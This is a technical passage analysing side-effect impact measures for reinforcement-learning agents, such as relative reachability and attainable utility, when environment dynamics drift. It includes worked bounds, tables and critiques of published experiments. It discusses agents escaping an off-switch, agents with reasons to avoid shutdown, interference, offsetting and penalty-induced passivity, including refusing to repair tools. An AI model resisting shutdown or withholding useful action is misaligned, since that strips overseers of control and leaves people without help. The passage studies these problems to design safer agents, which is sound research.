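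One step of the recursion can go wrong in two places. The model can give the wrong probabilities for the next state. Since every reachability lies between 0 and 1, misplacing a probability of $\delta$ changes their average by at most $\delta$. The reachabilities of those next states can also be wrong, by at most $e$. Choosing the best action adds no further error, because two maxima cannot differ by more than the largest difference between the options. After discounting by one step, we have

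$$e \le \gamma_r(\delta + e), \qquad \text{so} \qquad e \le \frac{\gamma_r\,\delta}{1-\gamma_r}$$

At $\gamma_r = 0.99$ the bound is $99\delta$. The error in reachability can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative once $\delta$ exceeds about 0.01. The penalty subtracts one reachability from another, so its error could be twice as large, and its bound is uninformative once $\delta$ exceeds about 0.005.

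This is a version of the simulation lemma, a basic result in reinforcement learning about how errors in a model turn into errors in predicted reward. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the usual bound is loose. It allows the model to misplace another $\delta$ of probability at every step, even after it has misplaced all the probability there is. They track how much the two models' predictions still overlap, and obtain the best possible bound. Rescaled for reachability, it is

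$$e \le \frac{\gamma_r\,\delta}{1 - \gamma_r(1-\delta)}$$

This is the repair-shop formula with $\delta$ in place of $q$, so the repair shop is a worst case. The error equals the bound if the agent's model treats repair as impossible when it works with probability $\delta$, or vice versa.

| Error $\delta$ in the dynamics | Usual bound on $e$ | Best possible bound on $e$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
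| 0.005 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 4.95 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 9.90 | 0.91 |

The better bound always stays below 1, but an error of one percentage point in the dynamics can still put reachability off by half its range. No proof can lower that figure, because an error this large does occur in the repair shop.

Continuing drift weakens the guarantee further. If the agent's snapshot is perfect today but the dynamics can move by up to $\varepsilon$ per step, the snapshot can be wrong by $k\varepsilon$ at $k$ steps ahead. Summing these errors with discounting gives a bound of $\gamma_r^2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma_r)^2$ on the difference between snapshot and forecast reachability. At $\gamma_r = 0.99$ this is $9801\varepsilon$, so the bound is informative only if the dynamics drift by less than about 0.0001 per step.

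A smaller discount factor helps by lowering the first bound, which is only $9\delta$ when $\gamma_r = 0.9$. But a place ten steps away then has a reachability of 0.35, so the penalty for moving away can be about as large as the penalty for breaking something.

Guarantees from research on changing environments don't fill the gap. Musavi and colleagues, for example, bound how much reward their planner loses by using an old model. Part of that bound replaces $1/(1-\gamma_r)$ with the worst-case time to reach the best state from any other. To keep this time finite, they assume that the possible outcomes from any two starting states overlap after a certain number of steps, so the starting state gradually stops mattering. This assumption rules out permanent damage, because an intact vase that stays intact and a broken one that stays broken never lead to the same state.

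### Estimates that can only rise

The agents that Krakovna and colleagues tested did not calculate reachability from $p$. They built it up from experience. At the start, each state has reachability 1 from itself and 0 from every other state. Whenever the agent moves from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$, it looks for every pair of states $x$ and $y$ such that it can get from $x$ to $s_t$ and from $s_{t+1}$ to $y$. The move may have revealed a shorter route from $x$ to $y$, and if so, the estimate of $R(x;y)$ goes up. In effect the update is

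$$R(x;y) \leftarrow \max\left(R(x;y),\ R(x;s_t)\cdot\gamma_r\cdot R(s_{t+1};y)\right)$$

This is sound in a deterministic environment with fixed rules, which the paper assumes, because a route that has worked once will always work. It isn't sound in the repair shop, even before any drift. Suppose $q = 0.01$, so the correct penalty is 0.251. Until the agent first sees a repair succeed, its estimate of reachability is 0 and the penalty is 0.5. After one success, the estimate is 0.99 and the penalty is 0.005, fifty times too small, because the estimate reflects the shortest way back but not how rarely it works. The learning method therefore reintroduces the jump that discounting was supposed to remove.

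Then the shop closes. The penalty for breakage should rise to 0.5, but failed repairs have no effect on the estimate, so the penalty stays at 0.005 even after ten thousand failures in a row.

Newly opened routes are also a problem, since they count as closed until the agent has used them. In the experiments, the agents explored less and less over the first 9,000 episodes and not at all in the last 1,000. An agent trained this way would miss any route that opened late in training, unless the route lay on its usual path.

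It would be natural to conclude that forgotten closures make the penalty too weak and undiscovered openings make it too strong. Because relative reachability is a difference, each mistake can do either:

| Mistake in the estimates | If it affects routes from the agent's state | If it affects routes from the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| A closed route counts as open | Penalty too small | Penalty too large |
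| An open route counts as closed | Penalty too large | Penalty too small |

For example, suppose builders have walled up a storeroom, and the agent then pushes a box across the corridor that used to lead there. According to the old estimates, the storeroom is still reachable from the baseline but not from the agent's new position, so the agent is penalized for cutting off a room that nobody can enter. If the builders have instead opened a new gallery that the agent has never visited, the agent receives no penalty for blocking its entrance. Errors that affect the estimates for the baseline and the agent's current state equally cancel out.

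Computer scientists have studied how to keep reachability up to date in networks whose links change. *Dynamic Shortest Path and Transitive Closure Algorithms* (2017), a survey, calls an algorithm incremental if it handles only new links, decremental if it handles only removed ones, and fully dynamic if it handles both. The update used by Krakovna and colleagues is incremental, but drift requires a fully dynamic one, which takes a lot of computation. As *Faster Fully Dynamic Transitive Closure in Practice* (2020) notes, adding or removing a single link can change reachability for a number of pairs that grows with the square of the number of states. If only one link leads from one half of a 100-state environment to the other, removing it changes up to 2,500 pairs. The agent would also have to know that the link was gone, and repeated failed repairs would be evidence of that, but not proof.

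Later work uses reachability estimates that can decrease. In their 2020 paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues trained a neural network to predict how soon the agent could reach various goal states. After each move, the prediction shifts toward the discounted value of the best action from the next state, which may be lower than the old prediction. In deterministic environments, the exact version of their method creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

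This fixes the problem in principle, but slowly. When a repair fails, the next state is the same broken vase, so the new target is the old estimate times the discount factor. With their discount of 0.95, and a plain table of values instead of the network, it takes at least 14 failed repairs to halve an outdated estimate. With a discount of 0.99, it takes 69. If each update moves the estimate only a tenth of the way to the target, as is common, the 69 rises to almost 700. Even without drift, agents using the network caused 0.22 side effects per episode on average in the box environment, compared with none for agents using exact values.

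*Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) uses a simpler estimate that reacts faster. Each time the agent acts, it records the state it is leaving and has $K$ steps to return there. If it returns in time, the reversibility score for that action moves toward 1, and otherwise toward 0. With a step size of 0.1, ten failures in a row lower a score of 1 to about 0.35. According to the paper, the score converges to the true chance of returning only if the environment is stationary. Because the score is a moving average, it still adjusts when the dynamics change.

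The score, though, measures whether the agent did come back, not whether it could have. An agent that breaks vases and never repairs them would get a low score for breaking them, which corrects the mistake about the shop that is about to close. But an agent that walks to its goal and stays there would get an equally low score for walking. The paper reports over 99.8% fewer falls in a standard cliff-walking task, but in its own comparisons most of the improvement comes from a rollback that returns the agent to its previous state after a bad move, which is possible in a simulator but not in a room full of vases.

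A designer could also keep the original update and have the agent discard old moves. Musavi and colleagues list sliding windows and periodic restarts among the usual ways to handle changing dynamics. An agent with a sliding window would compute reachability only from its recent moves, so a closed route would eventually drop out. But a careful agent rarely repairs anything, so the repair routes would drop out early whether or not the shop had closed. With a window of 1,000 steps, the penalty for breaking a vase could stay at 0.005 for up to 1,000 steps after the last repair, even if the shop had closed in the meantime. If the window were 50 steps, an agent that had gone 50 steps without repairing a vase would face a penalty of 0.5 while the shop was still open.

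## Attainable utility when options appear and disappear

Attainable utility preservation measures how much an action changes the reward that an agent could collect under goals other than its own. It penalizes both gains and losses, whereas relative reachability penalizes only losses. Penalizing gains seldom hinders ordinary tasks while the dynamics stay the same. But when drift is about to remove options, the penalty for preserving them can be several times the penalty for destroying them.

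### The penalty and its scale

The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \ldots, R_n$, which need not have anything to do with its task. For each one, the attainable utility $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most discounted reward the agent can expect under $R_i$ if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursues $R_i$ as well as possible. Writing $\varnothing$ for the no-op, Turner and colleagues define

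$$\text{PENALTY}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|, \qquad \text{SCALE}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(s,\varnothing)$$

The agent divides PENALTY by SCALE, multiplies the result by the penalty weight $\lambda$, and subtracts that from its task reward.

Suppose two auxiliary functions are worth 6 and 4 after a no-op. An action that leaves them worth 3 and 5 has a PENALTY of 3 + 1 = 4 and a SCALE of 10. At $\lambda = 0.67$, the paper's default, the action lowers the agent's reward by 0.27. Dividing by SCALE removes the units, so doubling every auxiliary reward would not change this reduction.

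If only losses counted, the penalty for the same action would be 0.20. Turner and colleagues also penalize gains because they want people to remain able to correct the agent. If someone is about to switch the agent off, escaping raises its attainable utilities compared with doing nothing, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage escape. In their experiments, a version that penalized only losses passed four of five tests and failed the one with the off-switch. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the essay that first proposed the method, argues more broadly that penalizing gains discourages an agent from gathering more resources and influence than its task requires, because these help with almost any goal and so raise most of its auxiliary values at once.

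$Q_i(s,\varnothing)$ already accounts for everything the agent could do from the next step onward, so the comparison with the no-op penalizes a gain heavily mainly when the opportunity will be gone by then. If a useful key will still be on the table one step from now, picking it up immediately hardly changes what the agent can attain, and the penalty is tiny. Some fixed environments have opportunities that disappear within a step, such as saving a vase about to fall off a conveyor belt, but drift can create them in any environment.

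### Relative reachability as a special case

Krakovna and colleagues write both measures as a weighted sum of $f(V_x(s'_t) - V_x(s_t))$ over sources of value $x$. For relative reachability, each $x$ is a state, $V_x$ is its reachability, and $f$ sets negative differences to zero. For attainable utility, each $x$ is a reward function, $V_x$ is the most reward the agent can collect under it, and $f$ is the absolute difference.

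To get from attainable utility to relative reachability, we need one auxiliary reward function per state, which gives 1 in that state and 0 everywhere else. We also assume that the agent can't reach the state a second time in the same episode. The agent then receives a single reward of 1 when it arrives after $N$ steps, so the value is the expected $\gamma_r^N$ under the best policy, which is exactly reachability. Without this assumption, an agent that could stay in the state would collect $1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \ldots = 100$ at a discount of 0.99. Turner and colleagues avoid this by capping the values at 1 when they emulate relative reachability. Finally, we count only decreases in these values.

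A designer can make these choices separately. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that relative reachability would pass all five tests if it used absolute differences and the stepwise inaction baseline. Consistent with this, Krakovna and colleagues' agents did well with that combination in all three environments where they tried it. So the advantage of attainable utility in these tests probably comes from how it compares values, not from its reward functions. However, attainable utility takes less computation because it needs one Q-function per auxiliary reward instead of the reachability between all pairs of states.

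Attainable utility and reachability depend on the dynamics in the same way, so an agent with an outdated model gets both wrong. Absolute differences and SCALE add problems that an accurate model does not solve.

### Saving what is about to be lost

Suppose a workshop's tools are broken and the only repair shop is about to close for good, so the agent can have them repaired only in this step. Its auxiliary values would add up to 90 with working tools and 10 with permanently broken ones. These numbers are invented for illustration.

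If the agent does nothing, it is left with 10, so SCALE is 10. If it has the tools repaired, it is left with 90, so PENALTY is 80. The scaled penalty is $80/10 = 8$, which subtracts 5.36 points at $\lambda = 0.67$. Reaching the goal in Turner and colleagues' gridworlds earns 1 point. Even if repairing the tools were the agent's whole task, the repair would leave it with a net loss of 4.36 points, so it does nothing and the tools stay broken.

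If the shop were staying open, the agent could do nothing now and have the tools repaired one step later. At a discount of 0.99, that leaves it with about 89 instead of 90, and the repair costs less than a hundredth of a point. Here are the costs of repairing the tools and of breaking them, at $\lambda = 0.67$:

| Action | Shop stays open | Shop about to close | Shop about to close, only losses count |
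|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking working tools | 0.007 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Repairing broken tools | 0.007 | 5.36 | 0 |

The change in the first row is what we want from an impact measure, since it should penalize breakage more when nobody can undo it. The second row is a problem because the measure penalizes the agent nine times as much for preserving the tools' value as for destroying it, even though the difference between working and broken tools is 80 in both rows.

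The first column also shows what an agent using snapshot dynamics would calculate on the shop's last day. It would be careless with working tools but willing to repair broken ones. Forecasting the drift correctly would fix the carelessness but introduce the opposite mistake of refusing to repair broken tools.

Turner and colleagues consider the method's tendency to encourage passivity an advantage, because a passive agent is easier to correct. How much harm passivity does depends on what happens when nobody acts. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) warn that a baseline in which the agent skips only its last action may push agents toward inaction when safety requires them to act.

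If the penalty counts only losses, it no longer penalizes the repair, but it still gives the agent no reason to make it. If the task doesn't involve the tools, the agent does nothing to preserve them under either version. Counting only losses would also remove the protection against an agent that escapes shutdown.

A smaller change would be to divide by the larger of the totals after the action and after the no-op. The penalty for the repair would then be $0.67 \times 80/90 = 0.60$, the same as for the breakage. A goal reward of 1 could outweigh that, and gains would still count toward the penalty.

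Slow decay can cause a similar problem. Suppose some machinery needs oil at every step, and each time the agent skips it, the total falls from 90 to 80 for good. The agent loses $0.67 \times 10/80 = 0.084$ points each time it oils the machinery. Over a 20-step episode, it loses about 1.7 points, more than the goal is worth.

### What SCALE does to harm

An action that only destroys options can destroy at most what the agent would have had after a no-op. As long as the auxiliary values aren't negative, PENALTY is then at most SCALE, and the agent loses at most $\lambda$ in reward. In the gridworlds, it loses the full $\lambda$ whenever it finishes the task, because the episode ends and it can collect nothing more. Turner and colleagues point out that the reward for reaching the goal is therefore $1 - \lambda$. The penalty for gaining options has no such limit. If the no-op left the tool workshop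 with a total of 1 instead of 10, the agent would lose almost 60 points for repairing the tools.

Below that limit, the penalty for harm depends on the fraction lost. A fall from 10 to 9 incurs the same penalty as a fall from 100 to 90, 0.067 points. If drift adds options and the total rises from 10 to 100, the agent can destroy ten times as much for the same penalty. If drift removes options and the total falls from 100 to 10, the penalty for an action that always destroys 1 unit rises from 0.0067 to 0.067. An agent in a shrinking environment could stop acting because of small losses that it used to accept.

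Under relative reachability, each permanently broken vase adds half as much penalty as the one before. SCALE can be useful here because it divides the penalty by what the agent can still attain. With one auxiliary function per state, no discounting, and values capped at 1, each permanent breakage halves the number of reachable states, so its scaled penalty is 0.5 whether it is the first or the hundredth. A hundred broken vases add up to a penalty of 50, compared with about 1 under relative reachability. So an agent that has already lost five vases to drift still has a good reason to protect the sixth.

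The 2019 paper also allows the designer to divide an action's penalty by the penalty of some mild action. *Towards a New Impact Measure* proposed this earlier, using a device that makes one paperclip as its example. The agent re-estimates the paperclip's impact at every step and divides by the smallest nonzero estimate so far, so that one unusually large estimate can't make all other penalties too small. Under drift, this unit of impact can shrink but never grow. If the paperclip's impact drops to a tenth of its usual size for a single step, every later action's penalty is ten times as large, even after conditions return to normal. If the estimate reaches zero, the agent stops acting, which is an intended failsafe in the essay's design.

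### From gridworlds to SafeLife

Turner and colleagues ran the first experiments in five gridworlds, including the box environment. Each auxiliary reward function gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1. They used 30 functions by default, but five were enough to stop the agent from pushing the box into the corner. None of the functions described this side effect. The method probably worked because the abilities to pursue different goals are correlated, so an action that ruins one option usually affects many goals.

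*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then tested the method in SafeLife, a much larger test environment that Wainwright and Eckersley built on Conway's Game of Life. In the Game of Life, each cell of a grid is alive or dead. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbors comes to life, and a live cell with fewer than two or more than three dies. A SafeLife agent walks the grid and can create or remove live cells next to it. Some levels also contain spawners, which create live cells at random, and the resulting patterns can spread far across the grid.

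The agent earns points for building gray patterns in marked areas or for removing red cells. It earns nothing for green patterns, many of which are fragile. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells at the end of an episode are from where they would have been if the agent had done nothing. Disturbing one pattern typically adds about 4 to the score.

The study compared five agents, four of which learned their policies with PPO and one with DQN. The DQN agent and one PPO agent had no penalty. A third agent was penalized for roughly the number of cells that differed from the starting state. The other two used attainable utility, each with a single auxiliary reward function. For the main version, the agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and the researchers trained a neural network to compress its observations into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The other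 version used a random weighted sum of the pixels.

For each task, the researchers usually generated four sets of eight levels and trained each agent several times on every set. These are the results for the main attainable-utility agent, compared with the unpenalized PPO agent:

| Task | Reward | Side effects | Agent with the starting-state penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, few green cells | Higher | 28% | Few side effects, but less reward than attainable utility |
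| Building, many green cells | Lower | 63% | Fewer side effects and less reward than attainable utility |
| Removing red cells | About equal | About 75% | Far fewer side effects, but less reward than attainable utility |
| Building, with spawners | 111% | 39% | Usually no reward at all |

On the static tasks, the starting-state penalty was competitive. If nothing else moves, the agent causes any difference from the start, so the penalty comes close to measuring the side-effect score itself. With spawners, cells keep changing whatever the agent does, and the agent with this penalty wandered erratically. Attainable utility does better here because cells that the spawners would have created anyway affect the values after both the action and the no-op, so their effects largely cancel.

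Wainwright and Eckersley had seen the same collapse. With a strong starting-state penalty, their agents' completion of the building task fell from 0.48 to 0.26 on static levels and from 0.48 to 0.03 on levels with spawners. On a removal task with spawners, even a mild penalty raised the disturbance of the random yellow patterns from 0.09 to 0.91, because the agent kept destroying new cells to get back to the starting state.

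The figures for attainable utility are less reliable than they look. The researchers tested the agents on their training levels. In a separate series of runs on the easiest building task, the same settings left just over half of the side effects rather than 28%, and results varied a lot between sets of levels. Four or eight auxiliary functions unexpectedly worked worse than one. The paper is also inconsistent about how the random weighted sum performed on the spawner task. It reports in one sentence that the method did extremely poorly, and in another that it matched the main version's reward and removed 48% of the side effects. The paper's discussion supports the better result.

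Nobody knows why the penalized agent earned more reward than the unpenalized one with spawners. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may have happened to guide learning in a helpful direction. If so, the 111% figure is weak evidence of how much the penalty would reduce the reward of an agent that had already learned its task well.

SafeLife is random, but its Game of Life rules and spawner probabilities never change. The results with spawners show that the penalty can cope with random changes of state, but they are not evidence about drift.

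SafeLife also leaves SCALE untested, because this version of the penalty simply averages the absolute changes. Breaking the workshop's tools and repairing them at the last moment would then cost the same, $80\lambda/n$ with $n$ auxiliary functions. The paper proves a limit on the cost of reversible changes for this version. If the agent can surely get from one state to another and back, and the longer of the two trips takes $k$ steps, then for any reward function between 0 and 1 the attainable utilities differ by at most

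$$\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}$$

At SafeLife's discount of 0.97, this upper limit is 2.9 for a trip of three steps and 31.7 for a trip of a hundred. It rises to 33.3 if drift closes the way back entirely. The actual penalty rises only if the auxiliary function depends on what the agent can no longer reach, and a single function may not.

### A Q-network that stops learning

Before the SafeLife agent learned its task, the researchers trained a neural network for a million steps to estimate the auxiliary Q-values. They then froze this network and trained the policy for another 3.9 million steps, gradually raising $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 0.1. Freezing the network gives the policy a stable penalty to learn from, and does no harm if the rules are fixed.

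Under drift, the frozen network would keep estimating what the agent could have attained under the old rules. If it had learned while the repair shop was open, the penalty for breaking the tools would stay at about 0.007 after the shop closed, instead of rising to 0.60. If it had learned while there was no shop, the penalty would stay at 0.60 after one opened. Krakovna and colleagues' reachability estimates can at least rise when the agent discovers a new route, while frozen estimates can't change at all.

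The network's values would also fail to reflect decay that happens by default. On the shop's last day, the penalty for repairing the tools would be 0.007 instead of 5.36, so the agent would be free to save them. This is better than the outcome with correct values, but it isn't reliable, because the same network would also let the agent break the tools.

The agents trained for two million steps on levels without spawners before moving to levels with them. But the researchers had already trained the auxiliary network on both kinds of level. Training it only on levels without spawners would have better tested what happens when conditions change unexpectedly.

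A designer could retrain the network after every change, but at a million steps each time, this only works if changes are rare and someone notices them. Turner and colleagues suggest training the auxiliary values and the policy at the same time, mainly to save effort. The gridworld agents already did this, and the 2019 paper proves that both the penalized reward and the agent's estimates of it converge. The proof assumes fixed dynamics and a learning rate that shrinks toward zero, so if the dynamics do change, the estimates adjust slowly. If an estimate is a plain average of everything the agent has observed, then after 10,000 observations under the old dynamics, it takes another 10,000 under the new ones to move the estimate halfway to its new value. A constant learning rate would react faster, but the penalty would then keep changing while the policy was adapting to it.

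### Later extensions

Later work has mostly extended the idea rather than repeating the SafeLife comparison. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) presents another method for avoiding side effects in SafeLife and discusses attainable utility as a possible substitute for the environment's own side-effect score. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adapts the penalty to agents that can't observe the whole state, by averaging the absolute changes in auxiliary utilities that the agent expects given its beliefs. It also gives a low penalty strict priority over task reward, so no task reward could justify repairing the tools before the shop closes unless a higher-ranked value favored the repair.

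An appendix to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* comes closest to a test under drift. An agent crosses a 10-by-12 grid inhabited by eight species. A hidden temperature rises and falls in a 50-step cycle, and animals appear more often when it is warm. The transition function is fixed because the temperature is formally part of the state, but the agent can't observe the temperature, so the dynamics drift from its point of view. Each species has one auxiliary reward, equal to minus the number of its animals in the agent's cell. These values are negative, so the usual SCALE would not work, and the experiment leaves it out.

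With a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.2, the agent harmed some animal on 22.5% of steps in longer runs. The paper also compares single 70-step walks that start in different seasons:

| Season | Total harm | Longest wait, in steps | Cells visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | 88 | 24 | 34 |
| Winter | 19 | 33 | 19 |

The paper concludes that a fixed weight is too permissive in summer and too strict in winter. The summer claim is plausible, but the winter claim is hard to explain. Moving one cell closer to the goal earns this agent 1 point more than waiting does, so it prefers to wait only if the unscaled penalty for that move exceeds 5. Halving the number of animals in every cell would halve the auxiliary values and therefore the penalties, so the agent should wait less in winter. The long winter wait may just reflect where the animals happened to be on that one grid.

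The walks also don't separate the seasons clearly. A full cycle takes 50 steps, so a 70-step walk would pass through both summer and winter unless the researchers froze the animal populations. If they did, nothing drifted during the walk.

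## What counts as doing nothing in a changing world

An impact penalty should fall on changes the agent causes, not on changes that would have happened anyway. The baseline is how the measure separates the two, so with a poor baseline the agent is penalized for other people's actions or escapes a penalty for its own. When the environment's dynamics drift, the baseline also has to account for the drift, which the agent usually didn't cause either.

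### Sushi on a conveyor belt

Krakovna and colleagues built their sushi environment to test the starting-state baseline. After every action, a conveyor belt moves a dish of sushi one square to the right, and a hungry human eats the sushi if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square. Two routes to the goal take the same number of steps, but only one knocks the sushi off the belt.

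With the starting-state baseline, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility took the sushi off the belt and got a scaled performance of 0, where 1 is the best possible. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, because it had no reason to prefer either route and usually took the harmless one. The penalty lowered performance because every state that contains the sushi becomes unreachable once the human eats it. The agent can avoid being penalized for that loss by keeping the sushi from the human, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference. With either inaction baseline, the human eats the sushi in the counterfactual too, and every deviation measure scored close to 1.

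Turner and colleagues point out that a starting-state baseline can penalize an agent even for the movement of a clock's hands. They say this baseline assumes that the initial state already suits people's goals, the inaction baseline assumes that the processes under way at the start suit them, and the stepwise inaction baseline assumes that people and processes keep adjusting to what the agent does. Drift weakens the first two assumptions, because an arrangement that suited the old rules may not suit the new ones. For example, open windows are a good starting state in summer but not in winter.

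### A vase on a conveyor belt

The inaction baseline has a different problem, which Krakovna and colleagues tested with a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase breaks if it reaches the end of the belt, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The episode lasts 20 steps. Ideally, the agent would rescue the vase and leave it alone. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98.

With the inaction baseline and discounting, agents using unreachability or relative reachability put the rescued vase back on the belt and scored 0. The vase breaks in the counterfactual, so rescuing it makes the agent's world differ from the baseline. Discounted relative reachability penalizes this difference slightly because the agent would now need several steps to reach states with a broken vase. Since the agent already has its reward, it can end the penalty without losing anything by putting the vase back, which is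 called offsetting.

Without discounting, the broken states are exactly as reachable as before, so a measure that counts only losses of reachability gives the agent nothing to offset. Measures that use absolute differences led to offsetting with or without discounting.

The stepwise inaction baseline prevented offsetting with every deviation measure, because one step after the rescue, the baseline already includes the rescued vase. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts this baseline because it penalizes each action only once and never penalizes inaction.

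However, some offsetting is desirable, such as closing a door the agent opened on its way out. Lindner and colleagues argue that an agent should be free to undo what it did to achieve its goal, but not the consequences of achieving it. None of the three baselines makes this distinction.

In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Krakovna (posting as Vika, 2020) suggests using the task reward to prevent offsetting. If the agent earned points in every state where the vase is intact, rather than only for the rescue, it would lose those points by putting the vase back. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting might also lead the agent to ignore the side effects of staying in those states. Many tasks have no clear point of completion. And an agent that keeps earning points after finishing its task has a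 reason to avoid being switched off.

Vika also proposes a hybrid, in which the inaction baseline restarts from the current state whenever the agent earns a task reward. The rescued vase would then be part of the baseline, but the agent would still have a reason to close the door if it had earned nothing since opening it. The hybrid works only if rewards are rare and mark real achievements. Lindner and colleagues would instead use a causal model of the environment to identify which changes follow from reaching the goal, and stop the agent from undoing those. This requires having such a model, and they leave open how to extend the method to tasks without a distinct goal.

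Offsetting also becomes riskier with time. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, warn that reversing an old change can do serious harm if people have since made decisions based on it. A shelf the agent put up on Monday may hold someone's books by Friday, but under the inaction baseline the agent still has a reason to take it down. They consider a compromise in which the agent plans a limited number of steps ahead and compares its plan with doing nothing over the same period. The agent then has a reason to clean up after itself within that period but not to undo older changes.

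### A definition of interference

Krakovna and colleagues gave interference a formal definition in their 2020 paper on future tasks. Their method gives the agent an auxiliary reward for remaining able to complete tasks that someone might set it later. To test for interference, we remove the task reward, so that the agent has only the auxiliary reward $r_{\text{aux}}$ to pursue. The value of a policy $\pi$ is then

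$$W_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{T=0}^{\infty} \gamma^T r_{\text{aux}}(s_T)\right]$$

Let $\pi'$ be the baseline policy, such as always doing nothing. The auxiliary reward creates an interference incentive if some policy $\pi$ has $W_\pi(s_0) > W_{\pi'}(s_0)$. An agent with no task can then gain by deviating from the baseline.

Their example has two states, $x_0$ and $x_1$, which we can think of as sushi on the belt and sushi eaten. The environment starts in $x_0$. The baseline policy leads to $x_1$, from which there is no way back, but the agent can also act to keep the environment in $x_0$. With probability $F(0)$ the future task is to reach $x_0$, and with probability $F(1)$ it is to reach $x_1$. From $x_0$, the agent could complete the first of these tasks immediately and the second in one step, which is worth $F(0) + \gamma F(1)$ if we leave out constant factors. From $x_1$, it could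 complete only the second, which is worth $F(1)$. The agent therefore gains by interfering if

$$F(0) > (1-\gamma)F(1)$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent interferes unless the task of reaching $x_1$ is at least 100 times as likely as the task of reaching $x_0$. It therefore interferes when all tasks are equally likely.

To remove the incentive, Krakovna and colleagues compare the agent with an imaginary reference agent that has followed the baseline policy from the start. Both set out for the same future goal, and the agent gets credit only when both have arrived. If the agent needs $N_i(s_T)$ steps to reach goal $i$ and the reference agent needs $N_i(s'_T)$, then in a deterministic environment the task is worth

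$$\gamma^{\max(N_i(s_T),\, N_i(s'_T))}$$

In the example, the reference agent is in $x_1$ and can never reach $x_0$, so the task of reaching $x_0$ no longer counts. Keeping the environment in $x_0$ is now worth $\gamma F(1)$, which is less than the $F(1)$ the agent gets for doing nothing.

The proof that this works in every deterministic environment is short. The exponent on $\gamma$ is the larger of two numbers, one of which is $N_i(s'_T)$, so the credit for any task is at most $\gamma^{N_i(s'_T)}$, whatever the agent does. An agent that follows the baseline policy is always in the same state as the reference agent, so it gets this maximum at every step, and no other policy can do better.

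In experiments on a version of the sushi environment where interfering means taking a longer route, an agent with exact values interfered once per episode without a baseline and never with one. For agents that estimated these values with a neural network, adding the baseline reduced the average from 0.64 to 0.05 interferences per episode. The baseline did not change the number of side effects in the other environments, as expected, since nothing in them moves unless the agent moves it.

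### The problem of the random seed

The proof depends on the agent and the reference agent ending up in the same state if both do nothing, which may not happen in a random environment. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a human who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. They want the agent to let this happen in those cases and to avoid breaking the vase in the other 90%.

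To do both, the comparison has to use the same random events in the actual world and the counterfactual. This is easy in a simulator, where a starting number called the seed determines the random numbers, so rerunning it with the same seed gives the same clumsy or careful human. Krakovna and colleagues therefore suggest defining interference for each seed separately, but they don't know how anyone could do this outside a simulation. Nobody can rerun real events without the robot to find out whether the vase would have survived.

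Suppose losing the vase adds a penalty of 0.5, as in the earlier example with no repairs, and only losses count. The first two columns below give the average penalty, and the third gives the change in the probability that the vase ends up broken. These are illustrative calculations, not experimental results.

| What the agent does | Same random events | Separate random events | Change in probability |
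|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.045 | 0 |
| Stops the human | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Breaks the vase itself | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Stops the human, then breaks the vase one time in ten | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0 |

If random events are drawn separately for the actual and counterfactual worlds, the human sometimes breaks the vase only in the actual world, and the agent is penalized for it. Stopping the human then brings a smaller penalty than doing nothing, so the agent again has an incentive to interfere.

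Lindner and colleagues favor comparing probabilities, as in the last column, instead of individual outcomes. They argue that a single counterfactual is a poor guide in chaotic environments, where tiny disturbances unrelated to the agent can change the outcome completely. When probabilities are compared, doing nothing carries no penalty and the agent has no reason to stop the human. But as the last row shows, the agent may also stop the human and break the vase itself as often as the human would have. That is a good reason to prefer a specific counterfactual to an average over all of them, as Krakovna and colleagues do. Since a specific counterfactual is rarely available, comparing probabilities still seems more practical.

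The attainable utility penalty of Turner and colleagues already works this way. It compares expected values that the agent calculates before anything random happens, so the penalty for doing nothing is always zero. No action can have a negative penalty, so this form of the penalty never creates an interference incentive, even if the values the agent calculates are completely wrong.

### The same drift in both worlds

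Drift breaks the proof at the same step as randomness does. If the rules change in the actual world but not in the agent's counterfactual simulation, an agent that does nothing no longer matches its baseline.

In the two-state example, suppose that the belt used to be off, so that doing nothing left the sushi where it was. Someone then switches the belt on, but the agent still simulates its baseline with the old rules. The reference agent stays in $x_0$, with sushi, while the real sushi moves toward the human. With both tasks equally likely and $\gamma = 0.99$, the values are:

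| Baseline | Value of doing nothing | Value of interfering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.995 |
| Inaction, current rules | 0.500 | 0.495 |
| Inaction, old rules | 0.495 | 0.995 |

An agent with an outdated baseline gains slightly more from interfering than an agent with no baseline. If the baseline uses the old rules, the agent gains from interfering whenever $F(0)$ is above zero, however unlikely that task is. The baseline can also be wrong in the opposite direction. If someone has switched the belt off but the sushi still disappears in the agent's simulation, the agent can throw the sushi away without a penalty.

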